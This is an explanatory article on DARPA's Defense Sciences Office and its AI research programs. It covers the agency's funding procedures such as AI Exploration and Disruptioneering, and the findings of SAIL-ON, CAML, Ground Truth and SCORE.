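# DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, AI Exploration and ASIMOV

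## What is the Defense Sciences Office, and which AI programs did it run?

The Defense Sciences Office (DSO) is one of the six technical offices of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. DSO pays universities, companies and laboratories for early-stage work across the sciences and mathematics, from quantum sensors to new materials. Since the mid-2010s it has also funded research on artificial intelligence, much of it on theory and measurement, such as how much data a learning system needs or whether software can assess its own competence. DSO is not DARPA's main AI office, and several AI programs that people credit to it came from other DARPA offices.

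### How DARPA works

The US government founded the agency in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027, according to DARPA. The agency has no research laboratories of its own. It distributes its money through its technical offices, each with a director and program managers. The program managers are scientists and engineers who come from universities, industry or other parts of government for a fixed term, usually three to five years.

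A program manager picks a problem, designs a program around it and persuades the agency's leaders to fund it. The office then publishes a solicitation, most commonly a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), which describes the program and invites proposals. The winning teams, which DARPA calls performers, do the research under contract. The program ends after a set period, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

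*DARPA/DSO 101* (Browning, 2018), a set of slides from Valerie Browning's time as DSO's director, describes how an idea can become a program. Researchers first talk to a program manager. If the idea looks interesting, they may get a "seedling", a small project of six to nine months meant to move the idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A full program, meant to move the idea from "possibility" to "capability", often lasts several years and draws on several disciplines. The slides also refer to the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions that George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s, wrote for anyone proposing research: what are you trying to do, what is new about it, who cares, what will it cost, and how will you know whether it is working?

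Browning also placed DARPA's spending on the scale of technology readiness levels, which the Defense Department uses to grade how mature a technology is. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. Level 3 is a proof of concept, and at level 6 engineers have validated a whole system in a relevant environment. Most of DARPA's money goes to basic research, applied research and technology development, so a program can meet its goals without producing anything a soldier could use. Other organisations, which DARPA calls transition partners, are responsible for turning the results into equipment.

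### What DSO is for

DARPA created DSO in 1980 by merging its Nuclear Monitoring Research Office, its materials science research and its work on cybernetic technology. According to DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office founded*, two later offices grew out of DSO, one for microsystems in 1992 and one for biological technologies in 2014. Subjects tend to start in DSO and move out once they are big enough to need their own office, which may be why DARPA has called DSO "DARPA's DARPA".

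The Information Innovation Office (I2O), DARPA's main office for computing and AI, has the remit closest to DSO's. In 2018 Browning listed DSO's concerns as new foundations, fundamental limits, complexity, applied mathematics and design, and social systems. Her entry for I2O covered trustworthy computing and information, and the place of people in the "information ecosystem". Roughly, I2O builds and secures information systems, while DSO studies what is possible in principle, in computing as in any other science. But both offices have hired mathematically inclined AI researchers, and a program's subject doesn't reliably indicate which office issued it.

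I2O also changed its name in May 2026, to the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), and the Microsystems Technology Office became the Multi X Office. DARPA (2026) described IPTO as a return to an old name. The original IPTO dates from the 1960s, when it funded early work on AI and computer networks. The new IPTO's remit includes "building the future of artificial intelligence", cybersecurity, privacy and the resilience of large systems such as power grids. A DARPA spokesperson said the agency expected no changes to its other offices in the near term, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*. Solicitations for programs from before the change use the name I2O.

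DSO's current AI work goes back to about 2013, when Reza Ghanadan arrived as a program manager. DARPA's *Dr. Reza Ghanadan* describes research on the mathematical foundations of machine learning and AI, with applications from genomics to robotics. In 2016 this research led to a program called Fundamental Limits of Learning. Engineers could already train systems that beat human champions at board games, but they had no general theory of how many examples a task requires or how close a given method comes to the best possible result. Browning's 2018 list of DSO's interests included "fundamental limits of machine learning" and whether researchers could use artificial simulations to test social science's modelling methods.

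DSO has never worked only on AI. An earlier edition of DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office* page listed "adaptable" AI and AI-accelerated learning under Collective Intelligence, one of six headings, alongside research on quantum devices and operations in space. The office now has four headings, and AI comes mainly under "Complex, Dynamic, and Intelligent Systems". DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA*, a standing invitation for ideas that runs until August 2027, includes topics from materials to "human-AI (artificial intelligence) ecosystems" under that heading.

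DSO's way of funding research has changed more than the subjects it funds. In 2023 the office reorganised itself around a larger number of Disruption Opportunities, two-year efforts to test quickly whether the hardest technical part of an idea will work (DARPA, 2024). It also began Advanced Research Concepts, through which it looks for ideas at an even earlier stage. By 2025 the office had shifted its emphasis towards getting results out of the laboratory. Bartlett Russell, by then the director, suggested that a "slightly less exquisite version" of a breakthrough might serve the military better, provided that it still beat existing technology and reached the field sooner (DARPA, 2025).

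### The three waves and AI Next

DARPA sorts the history of AI into three waves. It devised this scheme itself and used it to justify a great deal of spending.

In the first wave, programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules and the computer applied them, as in DARPA's example of tax preparation software. This works well where the rules are clear, but writing them by hand is slow and expensive. In the second wave, machine learning, software finds statistical patterns in large sets of data and applies them to new cases. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* gives the cost of collecting, labelling and checking that data as the main drawback. Labelling is less of a drawback now, because developers have since avoided much of it by training language models on plain text. In the third wave, which DARPA wanted to create, systems would understand and reason in context, and acquire new knowledge by building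 models that explain what they observe. DARPA hoped that such machines would "function more as colleagues than as tools".

In September 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years to bring the third wave about. The sum did not all go to new work. DARPA's *AI Next* describes a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs", so part of the campaign was a label for research that was already under way. DARPA divided the work into five areas:

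- **New capabilities:** applying AI to the department's own business, such as vetting people for security clearances or approving software for use.
- **Robust AI:** finding out how and why AI systems fail, which DARPA admitted that researchers understood poorly.
- **Adversarial AI:** defending learning systems against doctored inputs, corrupted training data and ordinary hacking.
- **High-performance AI:** getting more computation from less electrical power, and more learning from fewer labelled examples.
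- **Next-generation AI:** systems with common sense that can explain their own actions.

DSO's share of AI Next is hard to determine because both of DARPA's accounts of the campaign give a single total for the whole agency, with no breakdown of money or programs by office. Browning explained the campaign to the press, and ExecutiveGov's *DARPA’s Valerie Browning* quotes her on the "grand vision" of turning machines from tools into "trusted, collaborative partners". In 2019 DSO announced two programs, SAIL-ON and CAML, that dealt with how learning systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is close to the central concern of the robust AI area. AI Exploration, a scheme of small, fast awards that DARPA called a key component of the campaign, was agency-wide but modelled on a DSO procedure. It seems fair to call DSO a substantial contributor to AI Next, though the campaign belonged to DARPA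 as a whole.

### The programs and their offices

The table covers the main programs in the order in which DARPA announced them. STO is the Strategic Technology Office, a separate technical office.

| Program | Announced | Office | Program manager at the start | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Limits of Learning | 2016 | DSO | Reza Ghanadan | Find the mathematical limits on what a machine can learn from given data and resources |
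| Ground Truth | 2017 | DSO | Adam Russell | Test social-science methods on simulated societies with known rules |
| SCORE | 2018 | DSO | Adam Russell | Rate the credibility of published social-science claims automatically |
| CAML | 2019 | DSO | Jiangying Zhou | Get learning systems to assess and report their own competence |
| SAIL-ON | 2019 | DSO | Ted Senator | Help AI systems cope when the rules of their world change |
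| ASIMOV | 2024 | STO | T.J. Klausutis | Develop benchmarks for the ethical readiness of autonomous weapons |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | 2024 | I2O | Patrick Shafto | Find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do |
| expMath | 2025 | I2O | Patrick Shafto | Speed up pure mathematics with an AI "co-author" |
| CLARA | 2026 | DSO | Benjamin Grosof | Join machine learning to automated logical reasoning, so that people can check the results |

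ASIMOV, AIQ and expMath were not DSO programs. AIQ and expMath are easy to mistake for DSO programs because both are mathematical, as DSO's programs often are. ASIMOV looks less like DSO's work because Timothy Klausutis, who ran it, lists autonomous weapons, seekers and target recognition among his interests and came to STO from the Air Force laboratory that develops munitions.

DARPA funded Physics of AI, AIRA and ASKE as short AI Exploration projects, so they are not in the table, although they are often mentioned alongside the programs in it. ASKEM, which followed ASKE, was a full-sized program.

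DARPA ran several other AI programs in neighbouring areas. In ASIST, researchers built software agents that watched people carry out search-and-rescue missions in the video game *Minecraft*, inferred what each player knew and intended, and advised the team. In Habitus, researchers tried to capture local knowledge, meaning what a region's inhabitants understand about how it works, in a form that military planners could use. Polyplexus was a website where scientists posted short statements of evidence from the literature and combined them into research proposals. In CriticalMAAS, teams applied AI to the US Geological Survey's assessments of critical minerals, a slow process that involves extracting information from old maps and reports. MATHBAC, a recent program, concerns the mathematics of communication between AI agents.

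### Who has led the office

Stefanie Tompkins, a geologist and former Army intelligence officer, directed DSO in the mid-2010s and later became director of DARPA. DARPA's *People* page calls DSO the agency's "most exploratory office" in its account of her career. Two DSO deputy directors from those years, Tyler McQuade and William Regli, also served as its acting director. McQuade, a chemist, was at DARPA from 2013 to 2017 and returned in August 2025 as the agency's deputy director, according to DARPA's *Tyler McQuade*. Regli, a computer scientist, joined DSO as deputy director in September 2014, and GovConWire identifies him as acting director in its description of a video about the office.

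Browning, a physicist, was director by March 2018. She still held the post in May 2021, when ExecutiveGov (2021) listed her as a speaker at a DSO event alongside Tompkins. She later took a senior research post at the Pentagon and then moved to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Philip Root, a former Apache helicopter pilot with a doctorate from MIT, was DSO's deputy director and acting director between June 2019 and February 2022. Because Browning was still director in May 2021, he was probably acting director towards the end of that period.

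In February 2022 Jinendra Ranka, a physicist who had run his own company, took over DSO, and Root left to direct STO, which later issued ASIMOV. Root brought some relevant experience. According to DARPA's *Philip Root*, he was responsible for the legal, moral and ethical analysis of URSA, an earlier DARPA program on autonomous reconnaissance in cities.

Bartlett Russell, a neuroscientist, joined DARPA as a program manager in April 2019, became DSO's deputy director in August 2022 and has been its director since January 2025, according to DARPA's *Bartlett Russell*. Her earlier work included methods for building ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) into the design and testing of systems. As deputy director, she argued in a DARPA announcement (2024) that considering these questions from the start of a program produces better technology as well as better conduct, but DARPA gave no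 measurements to support that claim.

### Two program managers

Adam Russell, who shares only a surname with the director, ran programs that show how broadly DSO defines AI research. He is a social anthropologist with an Oxford doctorate, and colleagues called him the "DARPAnthropologist". He entered government in 2009 and spent about ten years as a program manager, first at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, and then at DARPA. His programs there included Ground Truth, SCORE and Next Generation Social Science. The Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell* describes their purpose as improving discovery and reproducibility in the study of human behaviour. All three dealt with how to tell whether a method or a published claim deserves belief.

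Russell left for a research laboratory at the University of Maryland in 2020, and in July 2023 took charge of the AI division at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In April 2024 the US government named him Chief Vision Officer of its new AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that worked on testing advanced AI. His job was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to the outside world, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The same announcement named Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, head of AI safety. Russell has since moved to a temporary assignment at the National Science Foundation. His years of asking how to test claims about people made him a sensible choice for an institute that had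 to work out how to do the same for AI, though it would be too much to say that DSO's social-science programs led to the institute.

Patrick Shafto joined I2O as a program manager in September 2023, according to DARPA's *Patrick Shafto*. His office is easy to confuse with DSO because his background would suit either. He is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University who studies the mathematical foundations of learning, and he spent the two years before DARPA at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Benjamin Grosof, a computer scientist who works on combining logical reasoning with machine learning, joined DSO the same month, according to DARPA's *Benjamin Grosof*. Both specialize in the foundations of AI, but they joined different offices, which is why AIQ and expMath came out of I2O while CLARA came out of DSO.

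## How did AI Exploration work, and what came of it?

Each award under AI Exploration (AIE) could be worth up to $1 million and last up to 18 months, and DARPA aimed to sign it within 90 days of announcing the topic. DARPA launched the scheme in July 2018, modelling it on Disruptioneering, a procedure DSO had introduced a year earlier.

### Disruptioneering

At DSO, six months or more could pass between receiving a proposal and starting work, a long wait for program managers on short fixed terms. In August 2017 the office announced a faster route for programs with total budgets of $5 million or less. According to DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017), DSO would aim to go from "idea inception" to a contract in under 90 days, and eventually in under 75. Researchers would have as little as 30 days to write a proposal, with at most eight pages for the technical part. A first phase of three to six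 months would test whether the idea had promise. If it did, DSO could pay for a second phase of 12 to 15 months. The first two topics were the design of mechanical systems and imaging through walls, ground and fog.

DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025) defines "idea inception" as the date DSO posts the topic. The target is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because the time a program manager spends developing the idea and getting it approved doesn't count.

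In February 2018 DSO set out the procedure in DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering (Defense Sciences Office)* (2018). Five months later DARPA extended it to AI research across the agency, reusing some of the text word for word. The launch notice, DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), called DSO's process "successful". DARPA was probably praising the speed of the contracting, since it was early to judge the research. Even if DSO had signed a contract on the day it announced the first topics, and both phases had been as short as possible, the project would have run until November 2018.

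### The rules for an award

DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), which was open for a year, set out the program's rules but named no research topics. DARPA then issued topics individually as AIE Opportunities, each open for at least 30 days. DARPA warned that it might disregard any proposal that did not address an open topic. The research also had to relate to context-aware, third-wave AI.

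Much of the speed came from the type of agreement. Every award was an Other Transaction, which falls outside the standard federal procurement rules, so the usual 45-day response period and the government's cost accounting standards did not apply. DARPA published a model agreement with the announcement and assumed that applicants accepted its terms unless they suggested changes.

Congress usually required a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" contractor (roughly, a company that has not recently worked under the full cost accounting rules) to play a significant part in these agreements. Otherwise, sources outside the federal government normally had to pay at least a third of the cost. The $1 million limit included this outside money, so an established arms manufacturer working alone could usually get no more than about $667,000 from the government.

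DARPA judged proposals on technical merit first, then relevance to its mission, then price. A successful team began with a feasibility study of about three to nine months. DARPA could then take up an option for a proof of concept lasting about nine to 15 months, but the two phases together were not expected to exceed 18 months. DARPA paid fixed sums when the team completed agreed milestones. It planned no further funding after the second phase, although it could extend an agreement if the team was close to a working prototype. Teams generally kept ownership of their software and data, and the government received a licence to use them.

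### One award, month by month

Proposals for DARPA's first AIE topic, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)*, were due on 17 September 2018, and DARPA told applicants to plan for a start on 1 November. That left 45 days to review the proposals, choose among them and negotiate the agreements. For each award, the first phase could cost up to $300,000 over six months and the second up to $700,000 over the next 12.

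The deliverables and months below are DARPA's, apart from two milestones that coincided with meetings, which the table omits. The payments are invented.

| Month | Date | What the team delivers | Payment (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2018 | Report on the planned approach | $60,000 |
| 3 | January 2019 | Report on a prototype | $100,000 |
| 5 | March 2019 | First code and final report on phase 1 | $140,000 |
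| 7 | May 2019 | Report on lessons learned and changes to the design | $80,000 |
| 9 | July 2019 | First results and proposed measures of success | $100,000 |
| 11 | September 2019 | Interim code and a scripted demonstration | $150,000 |
| 13 | November 2019 | Comparison with the best existing methods | $100,000 |
| 15 | January 2020 | Live demonstration on a real system | $120,000 |
| 18 | April 2020 | Final code and report | $150,000 |

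After month 5, DARPA takes up the option for a second phase if it judges from the report that the approach is feasible and if there is money left. Otherwise, the project ends after six months and DARPA has spent $300,000. In the second phase, a team whose live demonstration fails does not receive the $120,000 until it meets the milestone, however many hours it has worked. A team that spends less than its payments keeps the difference.

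### Three early topics

ASKE came from the Information Innovation Office (I2O). Its program manager was Joshua Elliott, a physicist who had worked on climate, economics and agriculture. Scientists put much of their knowledge into computer models, but building a model is slow and the result often contains its author's mistakes and biases. DARPA's examples included crop models, whose equations might need changing once researchers learned that ozone damage mattered. DARPA wanted software that could read a model's code, its documentation and the related papers, identify the model's assumptions, and update it. A second group of projects would automate the use of models. A user might ask what would happen if one quantity changed, or what would have happened if it had been different in the past, and the software would set up the right model runs and explain the answer.

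The second topic, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA)* (2018), was DSO's and asked for AI that could act as a "trusted collaborator" in science. One objective was to discover, directly from data, the equations that govern how a physical system changes over time. The other was to recognise when the data were too sparse or noisy for a reliable model. The software would then suggest the experiments most likely to help, and estimate how far to trust its predictions in conditions absent from its training data. The second objective seems more unusual because it gives the software the task of working out what to measure next.

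Physics of AI resembled these projects in size and purpose, but it was not strictly an AIE topic. DSO called for the work under Disruptioneering on 6 July 2018, two weeks before AIE began, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues disruption opportunity for new AI concepts* reported. Researchers were to build prior knowledge, such as known physical laws, into learning systems, so that the systems would need less data and behave more reliably. A common way to do this is to train a network to minimise

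*error on the data* + *λ* × *violation of the physical law*,

where *λ* sets how heavily the law counts. A network that predicts the temperature along a metal bar, for example, would incur a penalty whenever its predictions broke the equation for heat flow, even at points where nobody had taken a measurement. The method helps only if the law is right for the system in question.

DARPA's requirements for these efforts are much easier to find than the results. ASKE teams had to submit a final report comparing the accuracy and robustness of their systems with other methods, and by default they had to release their code as open source. But DARPA does not seem to have published overall results for any of the three efforts, so there are no common figures for comparing them. This may be partly due to the AIE rules, under which DARPA expected some teams to need its permission before publishing.

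ASKE probably led to a larger program, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM). Elliott said in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that he ran "a couple of small pilot programs" on AI for scientific modelling before launching ASKEM. He did not name the pilots, but ASKE was his program, and its name differs from ASKEM's by one word.

### AI Forward and the later topics

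Later topics varied widely. In September 2019 DARPA asked for ways to let separate machines, such as drones and ground sensors, work as a team without central control, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches CREATE program* (2019). For Gamebreaker, DARPA wanted AI to find the tactics or rule changes most likely to unbalance a game or simulation. DARPA's *Time-Aware Machine Intelligence (TAMI)* called for neural networks that take time into account.

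DARPA consulted outsiders on its next set of topics. In summer 2023 its AI Forward initiative, led by I2O, held two workshops for about 200 people from companies, universities and government. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes their ideas as informing the next phase of AIE. DARPA's own experts listed three research areas that trustworthy AI would need: theory to establish what a system can and cannot do, engineering methods to make systems work outside the laboratory, and better teamwork between people and AI. Bennet's (2024) *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* reports that DARPA invited AIE proposals on models of human-AI teams in May 2024. That fits the third area, but DARPA had been funding the subject for years and might have chosen it without the workshops.

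### Renewals and the end of the scheme

DARPA reissued the standing announcement several times and later capped how long each topic could stay open. The first renewal opened on 1 August 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches AI exploration funding opp*, and DARPA's *Program Announcement for AIE* (2020) followed a year later. The 2018 rules had set a minimum of 30 days for each topic, but the next version made 30 days the maximum, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces fast-track AIE program*. This may have changed little in practice, because AIRA had been open for 31 days and the 2019 topic on machine teams for 30.

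Another announcement closed on 29 October 2024. The last one that is easy to trace, DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), opened that December and closed on 4 December 2025. It made the 90-day target more like a cut-off by allowing DARPA to end negotiations if both sides had not signed by then, according to the text of the notice on OrangeSlices AI, a trade site for government contractors.

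DARPA does not appear to have issued another AIE announcement since. In June 2026 it introduced *AI Forge* (2026), a research program with the National Science Foundation for national security problems that AI companies neglect because they see no immediate market. The program overlaps with AIE in subject, but DARPA did not present it as a replacement.

For DSO, the practical successor to AIE is Disruptioneering, the procedure that AIE copied. In February 2026 the office issued CLARA, its program on combining machine learning with logical reasoning, as a Disruptioneering topic. DARPA limited each award to $2 million, twice the original AIE figure. The 2025 rules allow DSO 120 days from posting to award, a month more than the old target, and a topic can stay open for up to 60 of those days. If it does, DSO has about 60 days left for its own work, the same as a 30-day window left under the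 old target. DSO accepted CLARA proposals for 66 days, from 10 February to 17 April, according to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), which is slightly longer than its rules provide for.

### Did quick, small awards work?

Nobody outside DARPA can calculate a success rate for AIE, because there seems to be no public total of its topics or awards, no audit, and no budget line that separates it from the rest of DARPA's AI spending. Solicitation numbers give a minimum for the topics. AIRA was number 2 under the 2018 announcement, Gamebreaker number 5 under the 2019 one and TAMI number 3 under the 2020 one. If DARPA numbered them in order, there were at least ten by then, and the 2024 topic on human-AI teams makes 11. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since Steven Walker, DARPA's director in the scheme's early days, said that topics would keep coming monthly, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA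 Releasing New Project Opportunities For ‘Third Wave’ AI Research*. Even so, the sums were small by DARPA's standards. A hundred awards at the full $1 million would have cost a twentieth of the $2 billion that DARPA announced for AI Next.

How often DARPA met the 90-day target is also unknown. A figure for the last year would be hard to interpret anyway, because DARPA could drop awards that were running late, and these would then not count as late. Breaking Defense (2020) described the scheme as a way to engage university researchers before companies hired them, which gave DARPA a reason to move quickly. Nobody seems to have measured whether the scheme kept any of them in universities.

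That leaves ASKE and ASKEM as the clearest case of a small project growing into a full program, which was the outcome DARPA said it wanted. But Elliott might have got his large program without the pilots, because he had already pitched AI for scientific modelling when he interviewed for the job. Even if few projects grew into programs, that would not prove that the scheme failed, because a cheap feasibility study is partly meant to show which ideas to drop. Elliott also said that a high fraction of DARPA's programs should fail if the agency is taking enough risk.

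The best argument for small awards may come from another of Elliott's programs, which he did not name. Over four years he put $10 million to $12 million into older language-processing tools for finding causes and effects in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the tools with a fine-tuned model that worked as well on the first attempt, and in some cases much better. DARPA would not have predicted that change with an 18-month project, but it would have had an earlier chance to stop funding the work.

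## What did the larger programs test, and what did they find?

DSO's larger programs ran for years rather than months, and their researchers published far more than the AI Exploration teams did. The clearest results came from two programs, SAIL-ON and SCORE. In SAIL-ON, AI agents coped with some changes to a game's rules that they hadn't been prepared for, though often without detecting the change. In SCORE, researchers repeated published social-science studies and found that about half of the claims held up.

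### When the rules change without warning

A chess program trained on an ordinary board may play badly if the board gains a column. DSO began SAIL-ON in 2019 to develop systems that notice such changes and adjust to them without lengthy retraining. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or the interactions between them.

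DARPA complained that in earlier research, the same people invented the surprises and built the systems to handle them. In SAIL-ON, six teams built test worlds and the software that altered them, while ten other teams built agents without knowing which alterations to expect. The test worlds included Monopoly, *Angry Birds*, a version of *Minecraft* and image recognition.

The teams also sorted novelties into types. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, illustrate the final version with chess:

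| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player a piece too |
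| Complex phenomena | Environment | All pieces move forward a square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Each trial was a series of tasks, such as 100 games of Monopoly. At some point the software changed something without telling the agent, and kept the change for the rest of the trial. The baseline, a good conventional AI program with no means of adapting, went through the same trial.

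Evaluators scored detection and recovery separately. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before it. For recovery, they used two ratios:

*novelty reaction performance* = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it

*performance task improvement* = agent's performance after the change ÷ (agent's + baseline's performance after it)

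In an invented example, rents change at the start of game 41. The baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's novelty reaction performance is 45/60, or 0.75, so it wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did under the old rules. Its performance task improvement is 45/75, or 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline. If the agent raises its first alarm at the end of game 47, it has detected the change after seven games. If it had raised a false alarm in game 30, the trial would not count as correctly detected, even with a second alarm in game 47.

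Neither ratio includes the agent's own performance before the change, so an agent that was much better than the baseline at ordinary Monopoly could score well without adapting.

The Monopoly agent that Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* looks only one move ahead. It values each possible position with a formula that includes rents, property prices and the odds of landing on each square. If the dice start to favour some numbers, the agent updates its estimate of those odds and recalculates the rent it can expect. In an independent evaluation it won 76% of ordinary games against three simple opponents, compared with 64% for the next best team. After a change, it did as follows:

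| What changed | Trials correctly detected (easy / medium / hard) | Games won (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Class: new kinds of object or action | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Attribute: values such as rents | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| Representation: positions or colour sets of properties | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

The agent detected hard representation changes in only 32% of trials, yet it won 82% of the games, probably because its formula could handle the new layout without the agent detecting the change. It did worst on hard class changes, winning 29% of games compared with 43% for its best competitor, perhaps because a formula cannot represent a kind of object that its designers never imagined.

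The difficulty labels predicted the agent's performance poorly. The agent won more games after "hard" representation changes than after "easy" ones, and did best on "medium" attribute changes. DARPA had wanted a theory of novelty that included measures of how much difficulty each kind would cause. Holder and colleagues write that by the end of the program there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

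They also concluded that agents could recover without accurately detecting a change, and that identifying the kind of change did not help them much. People still did better than the AI agents on physics puzzles in a simulator based on *Angry Birds*. Holder's co-authors include Ted Senator, who ran SAIL-ON, so this is partly an insider's account. The secrecy that made the tests fair also made the results hard for peer reviewers to check, as the article acknowledges.

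*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test scenario in which an agent scored 1 for destroying the target without friendly casualties, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and understanding it well enough to justify aborting the mission, and 0 for failing. Under the Monopoly scoring, an agent could not earn comparable credit by stopping.

The problem persists with language models. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line, for example by making a folder read-only when the agent expected to write to it. The instructions stayed the same and the tasks remained solvable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best scores of seven models on the unaltered tasks, but the changes lowered them from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set and from 88.8% to 79.7% on another.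 Newer models may do better.

Agents often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause, and telling them about it recovered much of the loss. That seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that understanding a change helped little. The results probably differ because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a strategy known to work, whereas a Monopoly player can often carry on as before and still win.

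### Predicting success before acting

A system that cannot adapt would still be more useful if it warned its user when it was likely to fail. DSO's CAML program, which also began in 2019, aimed to provide such warnings. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a rider who chooses between vehicles after learning how well each can handle the trip.

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* calls such a warning a competency statement. It describes a system's strategy and expected performance in terms a person can understand. One might read, "On dirt roads this car drives slowly, and after dark it detects 90% of obstacles in time." To produce such a statement, the system needs a record of the conditions it has experienced and a summary of how it behaves in each, such as DARPA's example "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific and BAE Systems won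 contracts worth $20.9 million in total.

DARPA had the companies check the statements against performance in four ways, according to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024):

- **Coverage:** whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence.
- **Correctness:** whether it knows what effect each of those things has.
- **Fidelity:** whether it predicts its level of performance accurately.
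- **Reliability:** whether it keeps to the level it has stated.

The agents in these checks did not use their own reports to improve their performance. This made the reports' accuracy easier to judge, because a car that slowed down after predicting a crash might avoid the crash and make an accurate prediction look wrong.

BAE Systems tested the idea on a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The company generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk, and trained the network on half of them. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and its strategy (the pattern of activity inside the network). *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports coverage above 95% in the program's second year. Correctness was 90% when the system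 had to name the one strategy the network would use, and 100% on the easier task of predicting a distribution of likely strategies.

For fidelity, they used the Brier score, the average of

(*predicted probability* − *outcome*)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score punishes misplaced confidence heavily. Planer and Sierchio give their results as percentages, without explaining the conversion: 80% for a high-level summary of a few conditions and 99% for the full set. This is awkward for CAML, since the summary is the version that a person could most easily use.

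The results come from the company's own staff and from a simulator, and the paper gives no overall figure for reliability. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes a more basic problem. A system's confidence does not show that its self-assessment is right. A car that has never encountered ice may not lower its forecast, because its record covers only past conditions. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) offers a partial remedy in which the agent compares its predictions with what it observes during a mission and reassesses its chances of success when the two differ. This could help the car on ice, but only after it has begun to skid.

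### Recovering the rules of simulated societies

Social scientists can rarely check an explanation against the truth, because nobody knows for certain what caused a riot or a recession. In Ground Truth, some teams programmed simulated societies, so they knew why everything in them happened. Other teams could collect data from these societies but could not see the code. They had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen next and recommend ways to change it.

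Suppose simulated people move whenever rent exceeds a third of their income, and crime also rises where rents are high. A research team might conclude from the data that crime drives people out. Researchers could argue about this for years in a real city, but in the simulation they can check the code and see that rent is the cause.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method cannot recover a few dozen rules that a programmer wrote, there is little reason to trust it with a real society. But a method that recovers them may still fail with real people, who might not follow such tidy rules.

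### Scoring published research

SCORE applied a similar idea to real research. DARPA wanted algorithms that could assign confidence scores to large numbers of published claims, to save the time and effort of checking each one by hand. According to *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2026), the teams needed a database of claims, credibility estimates from experts and machines, and enough direct checks to test those estimates.

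The project drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Population Association of America's notice *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). The researchers checked whether they got the same result from the same analysis of the same data (reproducibility), a different analysis of the same data (robustness), and the same analysis of new data (replicability). For reproducibility, 128 of them examined 600 papers, and WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports a strong relationship between transparency and reproducible results.

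*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%. "About half" is a fair summary, but the methods disagree a lot. Suppose an original study found an effect of 0.40 and a replication finds 0.15. One method counts this as a success if 0.15 is statistically significant, while another counts it as a failure because the new effect is so much smaller.

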